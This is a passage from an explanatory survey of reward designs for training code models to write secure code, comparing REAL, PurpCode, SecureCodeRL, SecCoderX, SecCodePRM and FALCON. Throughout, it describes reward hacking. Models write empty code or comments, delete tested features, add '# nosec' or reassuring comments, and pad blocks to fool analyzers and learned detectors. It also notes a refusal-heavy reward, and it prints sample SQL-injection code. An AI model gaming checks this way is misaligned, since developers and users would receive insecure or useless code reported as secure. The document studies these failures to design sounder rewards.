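The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The paper describes averaging the two scores, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that won't run, such as one with a syntax error, gets −1 instead.

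At α = 0.5, a harmless program that does nothing earns the same total reward, 0.5, as a vulnerable program that passes every test. The first earns all of it for quality, and the second earns all of it for function.

Another possible rule follows Masud and colleagues' advice and gives security credit only to working code:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha) + \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} & \text{if all tests pass} \\ (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

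Suppose the item lookup has two unit tests. One looks up a lamp, and the other checks that a nonexistent item returns an empty list.

| Program | Tests passed | Flagged? | REAL, α = 0.5 | Gated rule, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound parameters | 2 of 2 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always returns an empty list | 1 of 2 | No | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Joined strings | 2 of 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does nothing | 0 of 2 | No | 0.50 | 0.00 |

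Under REAL's rule, the lookup that always returns an empty list beats the one that works but is vulnerable. More generally, suppose a flagged program passes every test, and deleting the flagged feature makes it clean but causes it to fail a share d of the tests. Its reward changes from 1 − α to α + (1 − α)(1 − d), so the deletion pays off whenever

$$d < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0.5, deleting the feature raises the reward as long as the program still passes at least one test. At α = 0.4, it raises the reward if the program fails fewer than two-thirds of the tests. Under the gated rule, a deletion that causes any test to fail always lowers the reward.

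The gated rule also has a drawback, because a model that rarely passes every test would rarely get security credit and would learn little about security until it could solve the tasks. Yao and colleagues show how the smallest model's answer to one database task changed during training. At first, the model pasted user input into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task called for OR. It switched to bound parameters before it corrected the condition. Under the gated rule, that switch would have received no security credit until the query was right.

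A correct and secure program still earns more than any of the alternatives. The tie does the most harm when a model rarely produces such a program, because the remaining options are all bad. SecureVibe, covered in a later section, explicitly ranks these outcomes in tiers.

REAL includes the functional score because early runs without it failed. When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone on CyberSecEval tasks, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which got the highest possible score because they contained nothing for the static analyzer to flag.

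### Results on two sets of tasks

The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering 17 types of weakness. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all about database queries. The team built it from hand-written programs that GPT-4.1 varied and extended.

REAL used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with a second model's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with a group average. The useless program and the vulnerable one still receive equal rewards under PPO. If the predicted reward is 0.4 for both, their rewards of 0.5 are each 0.1 above the prediction, so training reinforces both programs.

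The table gives the results for the largest model. "Works" means a program passes all its tests, and "clean" means the detector flags nothing. The imitation row shows supervised fine-tuning on the datasets' own secure solutions.

| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Imitation | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
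| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| REAL | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

REAL raised the share of SecCodePLT+ programs that were both correct and clean from 11.0% to 61.6%, compared with 46.3% for imitation. Four earlier methods for secure code reached between 9.8% and 14.0%, but they were not trained on these tasks, so imitation is the fairer comparison.

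With the quality score added, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 4 fewer tasks on SecCodePLT+ and 1 fewer on SafeSQL than when trained on tests alone. The smallest model had a larger drop on SecCodePLT+, from 73.2% of tasks solved with tests alone to 58.5% with REAL, and imitation gave it a higher combined score than REAL (45.7% against 39.6%). This fits the worry about the tie, since a weak model finds fewer programs that are both correct and secure. But the paper doesn't explain the extra failures, so they could also be failed attempts to write code that was both working and secure.

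In the detector-only runs, the smallest model behaved much as the early runs would suggest. After training, 92.7% of its programs on SecCodePLT+ were clean, but the share that worked had fallen from 12.8% to 7.3%. The largest model kept its ability to write working code, although its reward did not depend on whether the code worked.

### What training on tests alone did

The tests-only runs come close to the before-and-after experiment that the SusVibes results called for. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives these shares of working programs that were also clean:

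| Model size | SecCodePLT+ before | SecCodePLT+ after | SafeSQL before | SafeSQL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6 of 21 (29%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | 17 of 35 (49%) | 2 of 66 (3%) |
| 3 billion | 18 of 46 (39%) | 34 of 126 (27%) | 23 of 51 (45%) | 5 of 73 (7%) |
| 7 billion | 18 of 49 (37%) | 47 of 128 (37%) | 50 of 55 (91%) | 3 of 74 (4%) |

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote clean, working code for 50 of the 85 SafeSQL tasks. After training, it solved all but 11 of the 85, including at least 39 of those 50, but only 3 of its working programs were clean. So on at least 36 tasks, training replaced a clean working program with a flagged working program. At this model size, then, the change can't be explained by the trained model solving harder tasks.

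This is the strongest evidence so far that rewards for passing tests can make a model's code less secure, not just fail to improve it. On SafeSQL, the share moved the same way for all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Presumably the joined queries passed more often. But the effect depends on the tasks. On SecCodePLT+, the share for the largest model didn't change, perhaps because secure and insecure programs passed about equally often.

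Yao and colleagues don't explain why, but their example suggests a possible reason. A Python program that asks the user for a maximum price receives the answer as text. If it pastes "50" into a query, the database reads a number:

```sql
SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price * 1.2 <= 50
```

If the program passes the text "50" as a bound parameter without converting it to a number, SQLite compares a number with text. In an expression like this one, SQLite treats every number as smaller than any text, so the query returns every room and the program fails its test. The secure version therefore needs an extra step, `float(input(...))`, that the joined version doesn't need.

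In the example, REAL's model eventually learned that conversion step. The paper describes it as added input sanitization, encouraged by the combined reward. However, the program already used bound parameters and had the full quality score, so the conversion couldn't have raised the quality part of the reward, though it could have helped the program pass its tests. A model trained only on tests can reach the same pass rate by joining strings, so its reward doesn't favor the longer method.

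The result has limits. Every SafeSQL task requires a program to put user input into a query, so whether nearly all the programs are clean depends on a single habit. Ordinary training data mixes such tasks with many others. The models were also small, and the detector's false alarms may account for some of the flagged programs, though the same detector had accepted 88.2% of the largest model's programs before training.

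### The detector as its own judge

The evaluation used new tasks, but it scored quality with the same detector that supplied the quality reward in training. A model could therefore score well by learning to write secure code or by learning what this particular detector accepts.

On SecCodePLT+, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 142 of the 164 tasks after imitation and 124 after REAL, so REAL's lead in the combined score comes entirely from the detector's results. Oddly, the detector accepted only 51.2% of the imitation-trained model's programs, even though the model had imitated solutions that the dataset counts as secure. The model may have copied the solutions' logic but missed their protections. Or the detector may flag some secure code written in the style of those solutions, in which case REAL's lead partly reflects a difference in style. Running the detector on the dataset's own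 solutions would help show which explanation is right.

The same problem affects a comparison with security tests. In another set of runs, Yao and colleagues replaced the detector with the security tests that come with SecCodePLT+. At 7 billion parameters, 31.7% of the programs from the model trained this way were correct and clean, compared with 61.6% for REAL. The team concludes that program analysis is the better reward, but the detector did the scoring, which gave the model trained on it an advantage. REAL's model also solved more tasks (75.6% against 63.4%), a measure that did not involve the detector. The FALCON experiments, covered later, retrained a model with REAL's reward and scored it with security tests that were not used in its training.

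Off-the-shelf analyzers can be much less accurate than their widespread use suggests. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human verdicts on 1,080 programs written by language models. People judged 61% of the programs secure and Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human verdict. Labeling every program secure would have matched it 61% of the time. Because each program gets its own reward in training, an accurate overall percentage is little use.

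In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs and judged the programs' security independently. Their results can be used to calculate J, the difference between the rates at which a checker accepts good and bad programs. The table uses their figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models, and counts a program as accepted if neither analyzer flagged it.

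| Benchmark | Independent judge | Secure programs accepted | Insecure programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running application | 64% | 68% | −0.03 |
| RiskyPy | Language model | 14% | 6% | 0.08 |

The analyzers missed nearly every vulnerability on SecEvalPlus and flagged nearly every program on RiskyPy, so in both cases their results are almost no help in telling whether a working program is secure. RiskyPy is a special case because its designers chose tasks whose solutions trigger the analyzers. RiskyPy's judge is also imperfect, although it agreed with each of two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

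These figures suggest that simply putting Semgrep or Bandit into REAL's formula would add a term that carries very little information. They don't measure REAL's own detector, which the team built for the weaknesses in their tasks.

### PurpCode: teaching the rules first

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, July 2025) uses an analyzer differently. Its method first teaches a model security rules, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to apply them. It also trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

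In the rule-learning stage, the model received each coding request together with rules for only the weaknesses that request was likely to lead to, since there are hundreds of CWE entries. If the request was for a program that loads a YAML file, the model's reasoning was supposed to mention the danger of unchecked input and recommend `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The team sampled eight answers per request, checked them, and fine-tuned the model on one that passed.

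The team considers this stage necessary. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning was ineffective without it because the original model couldn't produce the right kind of reasoning on its own. The Olmo 3 researcher had encountered the same problem with fast algorithms.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, the team used GRPO and about 78,000 requests designed to provoke vulnerable code. To make the requests, they took programs that an analyzer had confirmed as vulnerable and asked another model to write requests that would lead to similar code. Amazon's CodeGuru checked the answers and reported problems of medium severity or higher. Starting the analyzer separately for each answer was too slow, so the team put many answers into one dummy project and scanned them together, which let them check thousands of programs in under a minute.

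The reward was at first 1 if an answer passed the check and 0 if it failed. The model learned that an answer without code is always "secure", as it had in REAL's early runs. The team changed the reward for these requests to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer contains code and CodeGuru finds no problem} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the model refuses and writes no code} \\ 0 & \text{if CodeGuru finds a problem} \end{cases}$$

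A refusal earns some reward because some requests explicitly demand vulnerable code, and refusing is better than supplying it. But 0.8 is so high that a model would earn more on average by always refusing any request for which it writes clean code less than 80% of the time.

The formula also doesn't measure whether the code does what was requested, so harmless code that ignores the request earns the full reward. Under REAL's rule it would earn only half. PurpCode guards against this by including other kinds of request in the same training run. About 46,000 are ordinary coding tasks, rewarded for passing tests, and 11,000 are basic security questions, which earn no reward if the model refuses or goes off topic. A model that stopped writing useful code altogether would lose reward on these tasks, but one that learned to recognize security requests and treat them differently might not.

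The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model, along with SafeCoder, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure examples.

| Measure | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, no problem found by CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| CodeLMSec, no problem found by CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
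| CWEval in Python, correct and secure | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| XSCode, answered with clean code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% | 51.1% |
| HumanEval+, correct | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+, correct | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% | 59.0% |

The guards seem to have worked. The model scored 97.3% on XSCode, a set of harmless coding requests that contain security-related words. A refusal counts as a failure, so the model rarely refused. Scores on ordinary coding tasks barely changed. The large gain on CodeLMSec is more persuasive than REAL's results in one respect, because one analyzer (CodeGuru) supplied the reward and a different one (CodeQL) did the scoring. The two analyzers look for many of the same patterns, though, so a model that learned to avoid those patterns would score well on both.

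CWEval is the only test in the table that requires a single program to be both correct and secure, and reinforcement learning did not improve scores on it. The scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the test has 25 tasks and that the whole gain from PurpCode is probably one task. A sample that small can't show that the training failed, but the result doesn't support the much larger gains on the analyzers' scales.

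SafeCoder raised the share of clean programs on CodeLMSec from 39.6% to 97.9%, but on CWEval the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 48% to 20%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of its apparent safety to refusals.

### SecureCodeRL: nothing to penalize

*SecureCodeRL*, from January 2026, uses the weighted sum described earlier, with 0.6 for function and 0.4 for Bandit's verdict. Because most programs failed every test, the paper replaces the share of tests passed with a functional score that rises in stages:

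| What the program does | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

Partial credit helps a weak model start learning, but it makes the problem with REAL's sum worse. A program that prints a meaningless word and has no security findings earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. A program that passes every test but has the worst security score earns 0.6. The meaningless program earns more than the working one whenever Bandit's findings lower the working program's security score below 0.4.

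The experiment was too small to show whether this matters. It evaluated four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 contest problems each. Bandit found nothing that lowered the security score, and the security term made up almost all of the average reward, which was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version. Only one version passed any tests, and only on one problem.

Many of the "clean" programs weren't valid code. In one version, only 15% were valid Python, yet all of them counted as clean. An earlier benchmark in the same paper has the same pattern. StarCoder2-7B had the best security score, 99.7%, but wrote valid code only 20.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-6.7B had the worst score, 96.3%, and wrote valid code 83.4% of the time. An analyzer that can't parse a program usually reports no vulnerabilities in it, which is a good reason for REAL's penalty of −1.

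### Ways to satisfy an analyzer

An analyzer's score can rise in several ways without the code becoming more secure. The table applies them to the item lookup. The third column covers models trained with an analyzer in the reward, and the last covers models that were given warnings or other security guidance without such training.

| Method | In the item lookup | Reported in training | Reported elsewhere |
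|---|---|---|---|
| Write no code | Return comments or a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Omit the risky feature | Always return an empty list | No | Yes |
| Use a form that the rules miss | Join the strings in a way the analyzer can't follow | No | Probably |
| Add a gesture of protection | Remove semicolons, then join the strings | No | Yes, but not in response to an analyzer |

REAL and PurpCode both reported models that wrote no code. Of the ways to game the analyzer, this is the easiest for a model to discover, because it requires no knowledge of the analyzer's rules. It is also the easiest for developers to notice and prevent.

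Models leave out risky features more often than the training papers suggest. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, examined four methods for making models write safer code and found that they often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. One model had written a working function that created files from a user-supplied path. With a method that steers the model's choice of words toward secure code, it produced only the imports and the function's first line, which would pass any security check. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reached a similar conclusion, finding that only 3.0% to 13.3% of programs were both working and secure.

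Lunghi and colleagues observed the deletion as it happened by running Semgrep after every line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, they removed the flagged code, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its own machine, and Semgrep has a rule against that setting. The researchers instructed the models to put the task first if a warning conflicted with it, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where the program had previously worked.

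Neither users nor attackers could reach the resulting servers. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, and the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. A reward based on real attacks would also have credited the change, unless it required the application to work.

It is harder to show that a model has hidden a flaw in a form that an analyzer doesn't recognize. Such forms do exist. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a program uses `bash` to run any shell script the user names, and CodeQL finds nothing wrong. If a model in training sometimes wrote the flaw this way, those attempts would earn more reward than the ones CodeQL caught, and training would make them more frequent even if the model didn't understand why they passed.

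On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues found that 8.6% to 12.1% of the warnings they gave to models were "silenced", meaning that the alert disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. This doesn't prove that the model disguised the flaw, because the program may have contained a second, unrelated weakness. Lunghi and colleagues tested four methods that used an analyzer, each on three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2. The models weren't trained in these tests, so they had no chance to learn over thousands of attempts which changes make an alert disappear.

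Gestures of protection exploit a different part of the analyzer. To avoid false alarms, a detector that follows untrusted input has to decide when the program has made that input safe. REAL's uses rules of thumb for this. If such a rule accepted any step that removes dangerous characters, this lookup would pass:

```python
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    owner = owner.replace(";", "")
    name = name.replace(";", "")
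    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
                + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Wiley's input contains no semicolon, so the attack still works. The *DualGauge* results showed that models already write guards like this without being rewarded for them. None of the training studies reports looking for such guards, so they don't show whether an analyzer reward makes them more common.

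By default, Bandit ignores any line marked with the comment `# nosec`, which developers use to silence warnings they have judged harmless. A model that learned from public code to add this comment could get the full security reward without fixing the vulnerability. Running Bandit with the option that disregards such comments prevents this.

Changing how the scores are combined would stop a model from earning reward by writing no code or by deleting a feature that the tests check, but it wouldn't help with flaws that the analyzer misses. If the analyzer misses the flaw in the lookup above, the code passes every test and gets a perfect quality score. It then earns 1.0 under both REAL's rule and the gated rule, the same as the version with bound parameters.

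## SecCoderX: a trained vulnerability detector as the reward

A fixed rule may accept the lookup that removes semicolons, even though wiley's attack still works. A language model might detect the flaw, because it can infer what code is for and what a protection has to achieve. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, a method that trains a model to detect vulnerabilities and uses its verdicts to reward a code model.

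Wu and colleagues object that each static analyzer covers a fixed set of weaknesses and languages. Many analyzers also need code that compiles, but coding tasks often ask for only a single function. Running CodeQL on thousands of attempts per training step is also slow, although PurpCode avoided a similar delay by batching its scans.

There is some evidence that a model can do better than a static analyzer. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small fine-tuned judge classified 95.5% of the programs in one dataset correctly, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL. But such figures depend heavily on the test. In the FALCON experiments, three general models that judged source code were right only 60% to 67% of the time.

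### Tasks that invite a flaw

Public vulnerability datasets contain flawed code and its fixes, but not the requests that led to the code, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write them. For each flawed snippet, the model described five or ten projects in which similar code might arise, then wrote a coding task for a project in C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python. The task had to make a particular CWE weakness likely without asking for unsafe code or hinting at the weakness. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 weaknesses.

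One snippet reads a default directory from a configuration file. Its weakness is CWE-59, following a link to a file the program shouldn't access. Gemini turned the snippet into a task to write Python code that creates a folder for build results at a user-supplied path inside a given workspace. The task warns against paths that lead outside the workspace, which is closer to a security hint than the instructions allowed.

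### Training the detector

The detector began as the general model Qwen3-8B. It learned from analyses by GPT-4.1, which followed the same steps for each program:

1. Summarize what the code does and how its parts interact.
2. List the weaknesses it could plausibly have, and the functions where they might occur.
3. Inspect those functions and decide whether each weakness is present.

Wu and colleagues name PrimeVul and DiverseVul as the sources of these programs in their main text. In the appendix, they name PrimeVul and CrossVul instead and report 37,000 examples in nine languages. GPT-4.1's prompt included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it in the analysis. Including the answer kept the verdicts accurate, but GPT-4.1 could have fitted its reasoning to that answer.

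The team then trained the detector with GRPO on another dataset, R2Vul. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the detector's reasoning.

In one of the paper's examples, a TensorFlow function writes to a table at a position taken from its input. The untrained model labeled the function safe, and the trained detector correctly labeled it vulnerable. But the detector's explanation was that the function writes to the table before checking the position, and in the printed code the check comes first. A more likely flaw is that nothing rejects a negative position. The reasoning matters because a detector that is right for the wrong reason may also flag the repaired version.

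### How much the verdicts reveal

Wu and colleagues measure the detector by F1, which combines the share of vulnerable programs it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The detector averaged 67.9% over four test sets, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4.1 and 65.1% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. About half the programs in each set are vulnerable, so a detector that called every program vulnerable would score about 66.5%.

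J, the difference in acceptance rates that Gupta and Joshi use, is more informative about a reward. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives these figures:

| Test set | Secure programs accepted | Vulnerable programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 20% | 19% | 0.01 |
| SVEN | 39% | 16% | 0.23 |
| ProSec | 32% | 11% | 0.21 |
| R2Vul | 74% | 29% | 0.45 |

On PrimeVul, the detector barely distinguished secure programs from vulnerable ones, accepting 88 of 435 secure programs and 84 of 435 vulnerable ones. PrimeVul is a hard test because a vulnerable function and its fix may differ by only a few lines. The detector did best on R2Vul, the dataset that also supplied its reinforcement-learning examples.

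The same calculation gives an average J of 0.22 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 0.26 after it learned from GPT-4.1's analyses, and 0.22 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved J on R2Vul but lowered it on the other three sets. It also made the detector more likely to label code vulnerable, which raised F1. The version from before reinforcement learning might have been a better reward, but the paper doesn't report training a code model with it.

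### Naming the weakness in advance

Each task was written around one CWE weakness, and the detector's prompt names it so that the detector can check for that weakness instead of searching for any possible flaw. Naming the weakness raised J from 0.09 to 0.21 on ProSec, but J stayed near zero on PrimeVul. The paper also reports an average F1 gain of 3.9 points, but this figure is unreliable because the paper lists identical results for SVEN and R2Vul without the CWE name, probably through a copying error.

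The drawback is that the detector may overlook a different flaw. Suppose a task is designed to provoke SQL injection, and the code model writes the item lookup with bound parameters but never checks that the requester owns the item. The code avoids SQL injection but lets anyone read another user's items.

The prompt does ask about other vulnerabilities before the detector gives its single verdict, so the detector might notice one. The benchmarks don't measure how often it would, because the prompt always named the weakness being tested. Training may even discourage the detector from reporting other flaws, because a repaired program is labeled "secure" even if it contains an unrelated vulnerability, and a detector that reports that vulnerability earns no reward.

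### A reward without tests

Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write good unit tests for so many tasks. They instead compared each attempt with the answer the code model gave before training. The reward has four parts:

- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds the program secure, and 0 otherwise.
- r_len depends on the number of lines. It is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
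- r_ast, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the program's grammatical structure matches the old answer's, ignoring names.
- r_fmt is 1 if the answer is formatted as a code block, and 0 otherwise.

The total is

$$R = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

For a correctly formatted program with a structural similarity of 0.5, this gives:

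| Length compared with the old answer | Accepted by the detector | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter to 50% longer | 7 | 2 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any other length | −5 | −1 |

An empty program can no longer get a high reward, as it could in REAL and PurpCode. But the rule also penalizes long repairs. If a ten-line function needs six more lines of checks, the secure version gets −5 and the vulnerable original gets at least 2. The last term multiplies the negative length score by the similarity, so a long repair is penalized more if it keeps the original structure.

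The reward doesn't check whether the program works. A lookup that passes the owner and item name in the wrong order has the same structure as a correct one, so it would get the same reward. If the old answer was wrong, the reward favors keeping the mistake.

The paper's before-and-after example seems to include such a mistake. The task was to add a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit, but both versions also refuse a string exactly at the limit. The security gain is also small, because the old version reserved enough memory before copying the string and could overflow only if something else lengthened the string between those two steps.

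### Whether the code still worked

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods made code safer by sacrificing function. They measure safety and function together with the effective safety rate (ESR), which scores a secure program by the share of functional tests it passes and gives an insecure program zero. Across three code models, the earlier methods SafeCoder and ProSec lowered average ESR by 14% to 54%, while SecCoderX raised it by 10% to 12%, a gain of 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

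The averages combine two benchmarks. These are the results on CWEval's 119 tasks before and after SecCoderX:

| Code model | Functional score | Secure programs | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.5% → 44.9% | 23.5% → 24.4% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.1% → 56.5% | 32.8% → 42.0% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.2% → 56.1% | 33.6% → 38.7% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

SecCoderX reduced functionality much less than the earlier methods did. SafeCoder, for example, cut the largest Qwen model's functional score to 41.3%. But SecCoderX still traded some functionality for security. After SecCoderX training, the same Qwen model wrote six more secure programs, but its ESR rose by the equivalent of fewer than two fully working ones. Its secure programs passed an average of 98% of their functional tests before training and 89% after, calculated by dividing ESR by the share of programs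 that were secure. This average also fell for the other two models, from 93% to 82% and from 81% to 74%.

Most of the average gain came from the other benchmark, CyberSecEval, where ESR rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points. This is less direct evidence, because CyberSecEval checks security with static rules and function with a 0-to-5 grade from Gemini-2.5-Flash. On ordinary programming tasks (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), single-attempt scores improved for all three models, so SecCoderX doesn't seem to have damaged general coding ability.

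The detector helped despite its many errors. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average ESR by 3.4 points, and leaving the detector's verdict out of the reward made that average 2.6 points lower. Still, a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family had a higher ESR without this training (41.8%) than the smaller model had with it (35.8%).

### Credit for blocks and tokens

SecCoderX gives one verdict on a whole program, although a vulnerability may depend on a single line. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) instead scores code as the model writes it. Its detector scores each block, usually ending at a blank line, in the context of everything before it. The score is the probability that the block is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so scores range from −1 to 1.

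To train the detector, the team compared vulnerable functions with their fixes. Blocks that the fix changed got the label "vulnerable", and all blocks in the fixed version got the label "secure". For a verdict on the whole program, the detector gives riskier blocks more weight:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose one block scores −0.6 and two others score 0.9. With τ = 1, the total is −0.14, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. A model could still raise the total by padding the program, since ten harmless blocks at 0.9 instead of two would bring it to 0.44. A smaller τ prevents this. At τ = 0.1, the total stays close to −0.6 even with a few dozen such blocks.

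*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against imperfect checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt. The model learned to exploit one of the imperfect checkers by padding its answers.

Yu and colleagues suggest using their scores in reinforcement learning, but their experiments only use them to find vulnerabilities and to choose among finished answers. When the detector chose one of 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for each CWEval task, 42.9% of the chosen answers were correct and secure, compared with 32.7% when the choice was based on the code model's own probabilities. A general reward model with no security training reached 38.7%, so more than half the gain didn't require a security detector. Choosing among answers is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, because the code model never adapts to the scores.

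*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens. A large teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each program and lists tokens that belong to secure code, such as safe functions and defensive checks. Each listed token earns 0.2. If the program has a vulnerability, the teacher also sets a penalty, which the method divides equally among all the tokens. The method adds these amounts to an ordinary reward for the program.

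In the earlier GRPO example, token rewards could credit the line with bound parameters even in the over-strict attempt that failed a test. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a vulnerability is often a missing check, which leaves no specific token to penalize.

But a model could exploit these amounts by adding unnecessary checks throughout its code. The paper limits the penalty to 0.2, the same amount it gives for one credited token. If that limit applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a single credited token cancels the penalty. A vulnerable program with three credited tokens would get 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from these terms, while a secure program with one would get 0.2. Quan and colleagues don't report looking for this kind of exploitation.

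The gains on tests are encouraging but small. On the C and C++ part of CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote correct and secure code for 38.5% of tasks with token rewards and 30.8% with the same training without them. The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, which makes the difference four tasks. The training without token rewards also didn't use the teacher's judgments at all, so the comparison can't show whether one score per program from the same teacher would have worked as well.

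### Code that persuades the detector

A learned detector reads everything in a program, including text that has no effect when the program runs. This version of the lookup is as vulnerable as the original:

```python
def find_items(cur, owner, name):
    # Both values were validated by the caller
    safe_owner, safe_name = owner, name
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + safe_owner
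                + "' AND itemname = '" + safe_name + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The comment and the reassuring names would not affect an analyzer that tracks untrusted input, but they might mislead a language model, and training would then make such comments more common.

The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on math problems, using a checker with fixed rules to compare its answers with the correct ones. The checker rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the team had a small language model review the rejections. This raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

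The team then fine-tuned the small reviewer, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But during training, the math model learned to fool it, and the best average score was only 55.6%. The reviewer's accuracy on existing answers had not predicted how reliable it would be when a model was learning from its ratings.

Huang and colleagues also tried to fool various checkers with empty characters and garbled text. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easily fooled, while those that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. SecCoderX's detector writes out its reasoning, and unlike the math checkers, it has no correct answer to compare with. SecCodePRM's detector gives scores directly, but it can also learn shortcuts. Yu and colleagues excluded two datasets whose vulnerable examples were on average up to three times as long as the secure ones,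 because a detector trained on them could have learned to judge length instead of security.

Wu and colleagues don't report whether their code models learned to use comments to change the detector's verdict. The CWEval gains show that at least some of the improvement was real, since comments can't change the result of a security test. Measuring how much was real would require tracking the detector's verdicts alongside security tests throughout training. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* did this with SecCodePRM as the reward. For the smaller of its two code models, the reward kept rising while the share of correct and secure programs eventually fell.

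## FALCON: comparing security rewards on tests the model never saw

Raising a model's score on a security reward is only worthwhile if its code also gets safer by a measure the reward doesn't use. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, from October 2026, checks this for REAL's analyzer, the SecCodePRM detector and the team's own method, FALCON. The team trained the same code models on each reward, then scored them with security tests not used in training.

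### Attacks without expected results

A model that writes a security test has to think of an attack and also work out how a safe program would respond. If it gets the response wrong, the test may reject secure code or accept insecure code. FALCON asks the model only for the attack:

1. The attacking model reads the task and the program, then writes probes, short scripts that call one function with hostile input. Its instructions forbid it to state an expected output or a verdict.
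2. FALCON discards any probe that fakes a result.
3. The remaining probes run in an isolated environment, which records what the program returned, which errors it raised and what it tried to do.
4. Fixed rules look for signs of a successful attack in that record.

For the item lookup, a probe could use wiley's input. The SQL injection rule flags a program if the hostile text appears inside the query string that reaches the database. It would flag the joined lookup, the version that removes semicolons and the version with the reassuring comment, because wiley's text reaches the query unchanged in all three. The version with bound parameters would pass.

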